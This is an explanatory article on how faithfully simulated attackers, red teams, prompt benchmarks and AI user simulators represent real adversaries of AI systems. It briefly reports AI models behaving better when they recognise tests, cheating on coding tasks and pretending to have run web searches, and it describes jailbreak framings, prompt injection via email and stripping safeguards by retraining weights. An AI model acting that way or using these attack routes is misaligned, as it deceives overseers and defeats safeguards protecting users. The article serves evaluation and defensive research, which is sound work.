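# How faithfully simulated attackers represent real adversaries in AI safety testing

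## What is a simulated attacker, and what would make it faithful?

A simulated attacker is a person, a group, a set of prompts or a program that plays the adversary in a test of an AI system. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse dangerous requests and add filters and monitoring. Before release, they want to know whether these safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Real attackers, such as fraudsters, spies and the occasional lone person trying to build a weapon, don't volunteer for tests, and a developer that waits for them to attack may discover a weakness only after it has caused harm. Developers therefore use simulated attackers and treat the results as evidence of what real ones could do. The quality of that evidence depends on fidelity, which is how closely the simulated attacker matches real attackers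 in the respects that decide whether an attack succeeds.

### Terms

A red team is a group assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses, such as a few contractors who spend a month trying to get weapons advice out of a chatbot. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, reports that the US military used the term as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines AI red teaming loosely as a structured effort to find flaws, often with adversarial methods.

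Any simulated attack should be based on a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a company's AI assistant that can send email and read private data. The attacker is an outsider who knows a little about the assistant and wants the data.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a user might present a request for malware as dialogue for a novel. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, such as a fixed piece of text that can be wrapped around any of a long list of chemistry questions to get an answer. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a strict standard under which the method must be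 automatic, or trivial for a human to apply, and must produce the same answers that unrestricted access would.

Prompt injection works differently, because the attacker doesn't have to be the user. It is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a line in an incoming email instructing the company assistant to forward its files. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and also uses "prompt injection" for instructions that users type themselves. Developers defend against many of these attacks with safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. An output classifier might block a reply that contains weapon instructions even if the question looked innocent.

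The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its goal within a stated number of attempts. If testers put 100 forbidden requests to a model once each and get 20 answers, the rate is 20%. The number of attempts can change the rate greatly, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows with simple arithmetic. If a request has a 1% chance of getting through on any one try, the chance that it gets through at least once in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. The 392 comes from a published study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival one, but sampled 392 responses per request for its own method and only one for the rival.

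Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, which an earlier comparison had ranked among the safest models. They sent it undisguised requests, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best sophisticated jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88%, though with a different judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success. Judges also make errors. In a worked example, the true success rate is 50% on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It still gives one system 60% and the other 46%, because its errors raise the first score and lower the second.

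### Who plays the attacker

Six kinds of stand-in are in common use, and they stand in for quite different people.

- Staff and hired experts represent skilled, committed attackers. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, experts usually had fairly open-ended time, and some got versions of the model without its guardrails.
- Bounty hunters are members of the public whom a developer pays for each successful attack. They represent the large, mixed crowd that starts probing a model once it is out.
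- Fixed prompt sets represent people who reuse attacks already in circulation.
- Trained attacker models are AI systems that learn to break other AI systems by practising on them, such as the one OpenAI describes in *GPT-Red* (2026). They represent a tireless attacker who keeps inventing methods.
- Volunteers in uplift studies represent amateurs. Uplift is how much an AI system improves someone's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the tools they already have.
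- AI models told to act as saboteurs represent a future model that works against its own operators. Researchers use them in control evaluations, which test whether oversight would hold in that case. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, see a parallel with the insider threat in ordinary security.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends gathering several kinds of evidence, including red teaming, existing datasets and automated attacks. It also asks developers to state which attackers they have in mind, which seems like the minimum. If a system resists every prompt in a fixed set, that is decent evidence about how it will handle people who copy old attacks, but very little evidence about how it will handle anyone else.

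### Eight ways to differ from a real attacker

A simulated attacker can differ from a real one in goal, skill, knowledge of the system, access, time and money, freedom from rules, willingness to adapt, and choice of attack route. Any of these differences can make the safeguards look better or worse than they are, depending on whether the simulated attacker is weaker or stronger than the real one. Clymer and colleagues examined most of these differences for a hypothetical developer that wants to justify releasing a model.

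A simulated attacker's goal is easy to get wrong because testers have their own interests. An employee with shares in the company has a reason to want the model released, and may not try hard to break it. Clymer and colleagues would keep anyone with equity off the team and pay contractors a bonus for successful attacks. A test can also make the goal too easy by letting testers choose the simplest requests from a set, which is easier than getting particular answers in a particular order.

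A crowd recruited online will probably be less skilled than a professional criminal group, and the gap with an intelligence service will probably be wider. But contractors hired for their record of evading safeguards are far better at it than the "novice" whom Clymer and colleagues worry about, a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

Either testers or real attackers can have the better information. A developer might publish a description of its safeguards on launch day that the testers never saw, which would give real attackers an advantage. But testers often receive a score for each answer they extract, so they know at once when the model has given them something wrong, whereas a real novice might waste weeks on a bad answer. Some tests withhold information from the attacker. OpenAI set its attacker model against an AI-run vending machine in its own office,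 and *GPT-Red* reports that the attacker had incomplete knowledge of the model and software behind the machine.

A faithful simulated attacker has the same access as the real one. If a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a test that only sends the model messages is too weak. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model briefly, which is generally enough to break its safeguards. When the model runs on a company's servers, tests usually make the attacker too strong. Testers send unlimited queries without hiding their aims, while a real user who did so might well lose the account. Clymer and colleagues account for bans by leaving testers' accounts open and adding hours to their recorded time whenever they would have been banned.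 A second team measures how many hours a ban actually delays an attacker.

Simulated attackers differ from real ones most obviously in time and money. Crowd exercises have time limits, and Feffer and colleagues found that some hurried testers kept returning to the same risk area because it was easy to get harmful output there. Harms that are harder to elicit, and possibly worse, can go untested. In contrast, a contractor with months of paid time and a budget for black-market jailbreaks will keep trying long after the many real users who would give up after an evening.

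Red teams have to obey the law, whereas a banned criminal can open a new account using somebody else's identity. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement to adjust for illegal methods, which is reasonable but makes part of the result an untested estimate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that organisations also frequently restrict what red teams may attack, and that this can create a false sense of security. But testers can attack more conspicuously than criminals, because nobody is going to report them to the police.

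A fixed prompt set cannot adapt. If a defence blocks one prompt, the test moves on to the next, while a real attacker might rewrite the blocked prompt until it worked. Automated methods can instead be more persistent than most people. One attack that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss runs 500 rounds of optimisation for every request.

The last difference is the route of attack. A team that only chats with the model won't find the flaw in the surrounding software that a thief would use. A test can also give the attacker a route that would be difficult to use in reality. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) criticises earlier test environments for AI agents (models that take actions with software tools) because they embed the injected text in fixed tool outputs. Such tests skip the step in which a real attacker has to get the malicious text in front of the model.

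These gaps don't cancel neatly. Testers in a single exercise can have far more skill than real attackers, far less time, and no way to try the route that matters. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report the gap, and to assume it is larger when testers worked on a harmless substitute for a task too dangerous to try. Measuring the gap requires comparing the exercise with real attacks.

### The typical attacker and the worst one

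People want two different things from these tests and often don't say which. If they want to forecast what typical attackers will achieve, the simulated attacker should be representative, but if they want an upper limit on what any attacker could achieve, it should be at least as dangerous as the worst real attacker.

The mathematics differs as well. Chouldechova and colleagues build a threat model out of three parts: a criterion for what counts as a harmful answer, a probability distribution over the requests that attackers make, and the conditions they work under, such as resources and information. An attack success rate then estimates an average over that distribution. It works as a forecast if the requests and conditions resemble those of real attackers. The worst-case version has no average in it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the robustness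 of a model $f$ as

$$\text{AdvRobustness}(f) = 1 - \sup_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \text{Risk}(a, f),$$

where $\mathfrak{A}$ is the set of attacks the threat model allows and $\sup$ picks out the highest risk that any of them produces. One attack that works fixes the score, however many others fail.

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model. 999 of them paste in an old jailbreak that no longer works, and one finds a universal jailbreak. A tester who draws a fair sample of 50 people will most likely see no successes and forecast a success rate near zero. That forecast is close to the true average of 0.1%, but it is badly wrong as an upper limit on how often a single attacker can succeed.

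By contrast, Clymer and colleagues design a red team whose members have more skill than a novice, as much information and a freer choice of requests. If they need hundreds of hours to get what they want, a novice should need at least that long. The exercise does not show how long a typical novice would take, or whether one would succeed at all. Clymer and colleagues accept this limitation, but warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

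In worst-case testing, a red team can only report the best attack it found, and a better one may exist. Its result is an upper limit only if a further argument shows that nobody in the relevant population could have done better. Clymer and colleagues argue that individual red teamers are more competent *on average* than individual novices, but the best of a million users might still beat a dozen contractors. They partly concede this, noting that once a model is public, a much larger pool of people can look for holes, and some will share what they find with no intention of misusing it. In the example above, as soon as the one successful person posts the jailbreak, the other 999 have it too, and neither the forecast nor the upper limit holds. Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working after release, searching the web and the black market just as a novice would.

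Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes giving the red team extra advantages, because a bad actor might put in much more effort than the red team can. This is sensible, but it makes the red team less realistic in one respect to make it more realistic in another, and we don't know how much of an advantage is enough. For example, it's unclear how much inside information would make up for six months of obsessive effort. The paper also says that more research is needed to relate red-teaming results to overall risk.

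An upper limit also applies only to the population it was built for, so one that holds for novices with $30,000 can't be applied to a government. According to *AI Security Priorities*, existing red teaming does not address the most advanced threats, such as a state trying to steal a model's weights, and there is no general standard for elite red teaming yet.

### Testing the model and missing the system

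Three critiques say that much AI red teaming attacks the wrong target. Wang and colleagues at Scale AI object that a large share of the research tests whether a model refuses bad requests. Real users meet a product with tools and memory, inside a wider system of monitoring, staff and other users. Much chatbot research looks for a single message that triggers a forbidden answer, which can make a model look safer than it is, because models trained to withstand single messages stay highly vulnerable over a longer conversation. Testing a model without the system around it can also make it look less safe than it is in practice, since operators can ban users and fix vulnerabilities after deployment. Because the results can be wrong in either direction, it's hard to know which way to correct them.

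Sinha and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of the older practice of cyber red teaming. They write that attackers exploit whichever weakness is easiest, whether it lies in the AI or in ordinary software. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system for weak points or exploiting its conventional software, and none of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. The review covers only published papers, and companies may well do more in private. Sinha and colleagues also repeat a criticism that jailbreak researchers often ignore easier ways to get the same material, such as a web search.

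CSET's critique of red-teaming software examined 23 tools and found that each one's design amounts to a built-in threat model. It compares the tools to the equipment given to people hired to break into a bank's vault, who will test the locks if they get lockpicks and the staff if they get personnel files. A tool built to trick an office assistant into leaking data by email will not entirely capture the risk that the same assistant wrecks the company's infrastructure with no attacker involved. More than half of the tools used an AI model to score the results, and none had explicit infrastructure for human scoring.

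A narrow test can still be useful. Wang and colleagues themselves want safeguards tested separately as well as together, since one strong safeguard can hide a weakness in another. But a team that chooses a tool for convenience is also choosing what kind of attacker to simulate, possibly without noticing.

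## How can anyone check that a simulated attacker resembles a real one?

The most direct check would compare records of real and simulated attacks to see what the attackers asked for, what methods they used and how often they succeeded. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies can do this, because the companies keep their users' conversations private. Researchers mostly rely on indirect checks, which compare the simulated attacker with something easier to obtain.

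### Comparing test prompts with logged conversations

The simplest substitute is to measure how closely the prompts in a test resemble what people type into a deployed chatbot. This requires logged conversations and a way to score how similar two texts are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations.

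Kaur scored similarity in two ways. One counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, and the other uses a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second when compared with one another, but less than a third of that, 0.057 and 0.055, when compared with real queries.

Most people use chatbots for things like homework and code, so a list of requests for bombs and malware ought to look different from ordinary use. Kaur also notes that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use and still close to real attacks. Checking whether it is close would take a large public collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of none, and thinks that building one should come before making the benchmarks bigger.

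Kaur also measured the distance between whole sets of prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Two fair samples of what attackers ask for should be close together, so unless these distances are mostly noise, at most one of the benchmarks can be a fair sample.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, instead looked for attackers in the logs. They pooled 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets and scored them automatically for toxicity. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's messages were toxic (36,288 conversations), and as a failed one if only the user's were (73,941). They compared the groups on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability.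 The jailbreaks were barely more complex than normal chats. On a scale from −1 to 1, where anything within 0.15 of zero is negligible, the average difference was 0.016, and the largest, for length, was 0.20. Creo and colleagues conclude that real jailbreakers are limited to a low level of sophistication. If that's right, the elaborate automated attacks in the research literature are a poor model of the typical attacker, though they may still represent the worst attackers well.

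The labels probably can't support this conclusion. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets a rude reply counts as a successful jailbreaker, while one who politely extracts weapon instructions may count as a normal user. Attackers who write in cipher probably escape the toxicity filter too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers, and 19 use ciphers to disguise the text. The most sophisticated attacks are therefore among the most likely to be labelled normal. Two of the six datasets also come from DEF CON, a hacker conference where attendees attacked models in organised exercises, so part of this "real" sample is simulated.

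### Comparing success rates

Another check is to compare how often simulated and real attackers succeed. Similar rates, such as 5% of requests for both, could suggest that a red team is a decent stand-in, but only if the comparison meets two conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing attack success rates. The two rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must be a valid measurement of it.

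They explain the first condition with a medical trial. A new drug isn't shown to be better just because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. A comparison of red teamers with real users can easily go wrong in the same way, for example if the red team's figure is the share of requests that succeed within 50 tries and the figure from the logs is the share of single messages that succeed.

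The second condition fails when the judge makes different errors on the two groups. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Both can differ between the groups even when the judge is equally accurate on each, as with the two equally vulnerable systems that scored 60% and 46%. A judge that developers tuned on tidy benchmark attacks might well make different errors on messy real conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of one model, Claude 2.1, for harmful behaviour, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

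A simulated attacker can also make requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 "harmful" prompts that includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A simulated attacker that asks for things no safeguard needs to block will often succeed, but its success is weak evidence about real attackers.

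*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) suggests that these problems are common. It reviews 76 red-teaming papers and finds that researchers often take their definition of success from an earlier dataset or judge without stating it. It also scores the same model outputs for harm in eight ways. The choice of scorer and cutoff changed the success rates, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and two attacks, but it held the attacker fixed, so the differences came from the scoring alone.

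### Building the attacker from threat intelligence

An older approach, from ordinary computer security, is to base the simulated attacker on evidence about real ones. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that investigators have seen in real intrusions, such as sending an employee a malicious attachment. In adversary emulation, a red team picks a known criminal or state group, looks up its techniques and uses them against the client's systems. The client can then say which real attacker the test imitated, and anyone can check each step of the imitation against the catalogue.

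The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes a stricter test for European banks, with separate roles for intelligence and attack. A threat intelligence provider studies who is likely to target the bank and what they could learn about it, including from the dark web. This research becomes a set of attack scenarios, which red team testers carry out on the bank's live systems. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, so it also shows whether the bank's defenders notice the attack and how they respond. Subject to a legal review, the testers may use stolen-password data, deceptive phone calls or people who enter the bank under a false pretext.

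All this is expensive and somewhat dangerous, since a mistake could crash a live payment system. The normal interval between tests under the framework is three years. EU law now requires significant institutions to run threat-led tests at least that often, according to *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

Parts of this would transfer to AI quite easily. A developer could have a red team attack its live service without telling the staff who monitor accounts, which would test the bans and investigations that a laboratory exercise leaves out. The intelligence is harder to transfer. Banks have decades of experience with thieves, whereas an AI developer worried about a novice with a biological weapon has very few cases to study. Threat intelligence also describes only attackers whom somebody noticed, so a red team that copies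 them faithfully may be copying the less careful ones, and it will miss methods that nobody has used yet. A three-year interval is too long for a developer that releases several models a year.

### Decoys that record live attacks

A honeypot is a decoy system that looks worth attacking and records what attackers do to it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so nearly everything it records is hostile or at least suspicious. This makes honeypots one of the few ways outsiders can observe real attackers without access to a company's logs.

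Decoys that imitate AI systems are new. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes one that mimics the interface through which programs send requests to a language model and records attacks from across the internet. Earlier researchers built decoys that copy five such interfaces, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they concentrated on analysing the data and did not map the attacks in detail. A red team could use such a map to check whether its list of attacks includes the ones that real intruders try first.

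Other honeypots are designed to detect AI agents that carry out attacks. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces the idea to late 2024, when researchers planted prompt injections in decoys so that an attacking agent would reveal itself or sabotage its own attack. This method is becoming less reliable because developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection. Attackers can also learn to spot decoys. One AI hacking tool correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time when they didn't.

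So a honeypot may overrepresent careless attackers, much as threat intelligence does. It also records only people who attack exposed systems. It misses a fraudster with an ordinary chatbot account and a user who spends three weeks coaxing a model into explaining how to make a toxin. Evidence about those attackers has to come from the service they use.

### Replaying production traffic

Developers can build tests from a service's own logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is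 used to predict how often the model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to check the prediction.

This is the only one of these checks with a built-in way to be proved wrong, and its record is mixed. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions from a set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because earlier models had failed on them, were right in 7 of 13, about the rate expected by chance. This is evidence that a test full of hard cases can predict typical use poorly. But assuming no change from the previous model did about as well overall as the method at predicting the rates for GPT-5.4.

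Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users were asking contributed less to the errors.

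Tools are especially hard to simulate because a model that edits files or searches a company's database needs a response to each action. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a second AI model simulated the tools' responses, and another model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the matching code, records of past tool responses and other information, the figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean guessing.

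Better engineering won't fix some weaknesses of using replayed conversations to study attackers. The user's messages are fixed, so if the new model refuses a request that the old one answered, there is no record of what the attacker would have typed next. The sample also leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, API use, and everyone who declined to share data for model improvement. Someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to choose one of these options. Even without these gaps, most rare attacks would be missing. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of 1 million.

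Outsiders can replay public logs instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. The forecasts were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Old chats contain few examples of models using tools, and prompt injection does much of its damage when models use tools.

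### Do simulated users behave like people?

A replayed user can't react, so many tests have an AI model play the user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons between simulated and human users were still scarce. Two larger studies followed in 2026, both on τ-bench, a test in which an AI customer-service agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase.

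Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 AI simulators play the customer on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. For each habit, such as politeness, they compared the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$ using

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100,$$

which gives 100 for a perfect match. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were in 15.3%, which works out at about 48. The researchers averaged many such scores with measures of how well the simulator matched people's success rates and their ratings of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 against each other on this index. The best simulator scored 76.0.

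The simulated customers were too easy to deal with, supplying all the relevant details at once and rarely getting angry. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, and neither were four models that developers had trained specifically to do so. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulator to behave more like the humans in their data, some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

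*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers of an AI agent with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix the results. The simulated customers least resembled speakers of African American English and Indian English.

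These people were participants playing customers, not attackers, and they may not behave much like real customers either. Still, a model that is too polite and forthcoming as a customer probably imitates a fraudster imperfectly too. A simulated attacker that states a harmful purpose in the first message is easier to catch than one that reveals it gradually, which would make safeguards look better than they are. This concern applies mainly to models instructed to play an attacker. A model trained to attack successfully has a different problem, because its training rewards success whether or not any human would attack that way.

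Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping simulators for the full test, repeating a smaller, varied subset of it with people, and reporting whether the main conclusions still hold. A similar check seems feasible for red teaming, although the people would still be hired testers rather than real attackers.

### Rating how realistic a conversation looks

An easier check is to ask an AI judge whether a simulated conversation looks real. Researchers developed it to address a slightly different problem. Models often recognise tests and may behave better in them, so a recognisable test can miss bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that a GPT-5.2 detector classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones.

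*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports a "realism win rate", which is how often a judge shown one simulated conversation and one real one picks the simulated one as more realistic. The simulated conversations came from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model plays both the user and the surrounding software to test another model. Petri's conversations about coding tasks won 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the researchers supplied real instructions, tool descriptions and code from deployed systems. The added realism had no clear effect on how often the model under test cheated on its tasks.

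The same work found a serious problem with using this measure on attackers. When the judge compared real conversations with each other, it rated those containing harmful requests as the least realistic. A developer who adjusted a simulated attacker to score well would therefore make it behave more like an ordinary user and less like a real attacker. A different judge, Gemini 3 Pro, showed less of this bias.

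Including real misbehaviour in the comparison set can reduce the problem. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from real sessions and has the simulation continue them. Its 30 comparison sessions include 10 in which the model really misbehaved, so the judge can't assume that any session with misbehaviour is simulated. It also scores each continuation against the session it continues, which shows whether the simulation reduced realism. A version for attackers would need real attacks as the comparison set, so it would face the same shortage of data as Kaur's comparison.

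Realism scores also depend on how the judging is set up. In experiments in March and April 2026, Menon showed judges the same pairs of conversations in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured whichever came second so strongly that the simulated conversation's win rate moved by 30 to 43 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.5 the shift was 7 to 9 points. Menon then had the judges rate each conversation alone, from 0 to 10, and no simulated conversation scored higher than any real one. Those ratings imply a win rate of zero, yet the simulated conversations had won 28% to 45% of the direct comparisons with Sonnet as judge. The comparison included only ten real conversations, so the exact figures may not generalise. But swapping the order is easy, and a realism score obtained without doing so is weak evidence.

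### Independent teams and the flaws nobody found

The last check compares the findings of two teams that attack the same system separately, and it needs no data on real attackers. The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and let them go, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks.

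As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer's in-house team finds 40 flaws in a model's safeguards and an outside team finds 25, with 10 flaws on both lists. The outsiders found 10 of the 40 flaws on the in-house list, or a quarter. If they were equally good at finding all the others, then their 25 flaws are a quarter of the total:

$$N = \frac{40 \times 25}{10} = 100.$$

Together the teams found $40 + 25 - 10 = 55$ different flaws, which leaves about 45 that neither has seen.

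The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is almost never true. Suppose the system has 200 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 180 are hard. The in-house team finds 16 easy flaws and 24 hard ones, and the outsiders find 10 easy and 15 hard. By chance alone, about 8 of the easy flaws and 2 of the hard ones will be on both lists. The teams have again found 40 and 25 flaws, with 10 in common, so the formula again gives a total of 100. That would mean they missed 45 flaws, but they actually missed 145. The estimate is too low because both teams found many of the same easy flaws, which increased the overlap.

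Teams that deliberately divide the work create the opposite error. If one tests chemistry questions and the other tests computer hacking, they might share only 2 flaws, and the formula would estimate 500 in total. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same flaw. Two role-play jailbreaks with different characters could count as one flaw or two. If a stricter rule cut the overlap from 10 to 5, the estimated total would double to 200.

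The calculation leaves out flaws that neither team would look for. If both teams write only in English, flaws in how the model handles Swahili won't appear on either list, however many there are. This matters most for fidelity, because real attackers may look in places that no professional tester considers.

Since the 1990s, software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a piece of code by comparing what different reviewers found in it. Its use in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails, is more controversial. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like the discovery of species and estimates the chance that a flaw remains even when a long run has found none. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing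 because the samples aren't independent and it's often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) supports such estimates but limits their guarantees to flaws that the same fuzzer, or an attacker with a similar one, could reach. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing the estimators on artificial programs where the right answer is known. Red teamers could do something similar by planting known weaknesses in a model and counting how many each team finds.

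Independent checks are also hard to get in AI safety. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it as a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Although the institute designs its own scenarios, two teams using the same tool will tend to find the same flaws, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

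Even very different methods can agree for the wrong reason. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by their behaviour in ordinary WildChat conversations and compared the result with a ranking from Petri, which uses invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. They suggest that the WildChat ranking may reflect a general tendency that also governs high-stakes behaviour, or that common, minor faults may drive both rankings, but they don't know which. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is very weak evidence about dangerous behaviour.

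### What AI developers publish

OpenAI has published the most complete check: it made forecasts and later compared them with real traffic, including the forecast that was off by a factor of 21. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI has started using the method alongside red teaming in its safety reviews before release. OpenAI has also compared GPT-Red, its trained attacker model, with human attackers. Anthropic publishes its work on realism and releases its tool for free. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added features to make the simulated conversations harder to recognise as tests. Both companies also report on actual misuse of their models, and these reports are the closest the field has to public threat intelligence.

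The forecasts and realism scores measure how well a test reproduces ordinary use, or how real it looks to a model, but not whether the simulated attackers behave like real ones. The companies could check this by comparing their red teams' transcripts with the logs they hold of accounts banned for misuse. No developer appears to publish that comparison as a routine part of a model release, or to report how far the findings of separate red teams overlap.

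Safety disclosures often omit even basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Precise figures can also be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led Claude 2, an older model, to produce a response worse than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't work out how often a user who sent one of those four prompts would have received a harmful answer.

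## Does a defence that stops known attacks stop an attacker who adapts?

A defence that stops known attacks often fails against an attacker who adapts, and a test that uses only known attacks gives little reason to expect otherwise. Researchers have tested many defences for language models with static testing, which means replaying a fixed list of old attacks and counting how many still work. When other researchers attacked some of the same defences and used failed attempts to improve later ones, they broke most of those defences. It's less clear what this implies about real attackers, who have to decide whether the effort is worth it.

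### Replaying old attacks

A static test takes little effort to run because somebody else has already written the attacks. A researcher can download them and run them against a defended model overnight. Anyone can repeat the test, and every defence faces the same attacks. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, is a popular choice for testing prompt injection. It gives an AI agent simulated tools for tasks such as email, travel booking and banking. Some of the material the agent reads contains a planted instruction, and AgentDojo supplies ready-made wordings for it.

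But the people who build defences can see the same list. If they train a model on those attacks, it may learn to ignore the familiar wordings without becoming much harder to fool with new ones. Companies also patch attacks that circulate widely. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly for this reason, so they reworded the jailbreaks but kept the underlying technique. A low attack success rate on a static test may therefore only mean that the attacks are old.

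Image recognition researchers ran into a similar problem years ago. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and the standard way to find those changes uses gradients, which indicate how altering each pixel would affect the answer. Some defences made the gradients useless, so the standard attack failed even though the classifier was still vulnerable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that work around this and that defeated seven of the nine defences a major machine learning conference had accepted that year.

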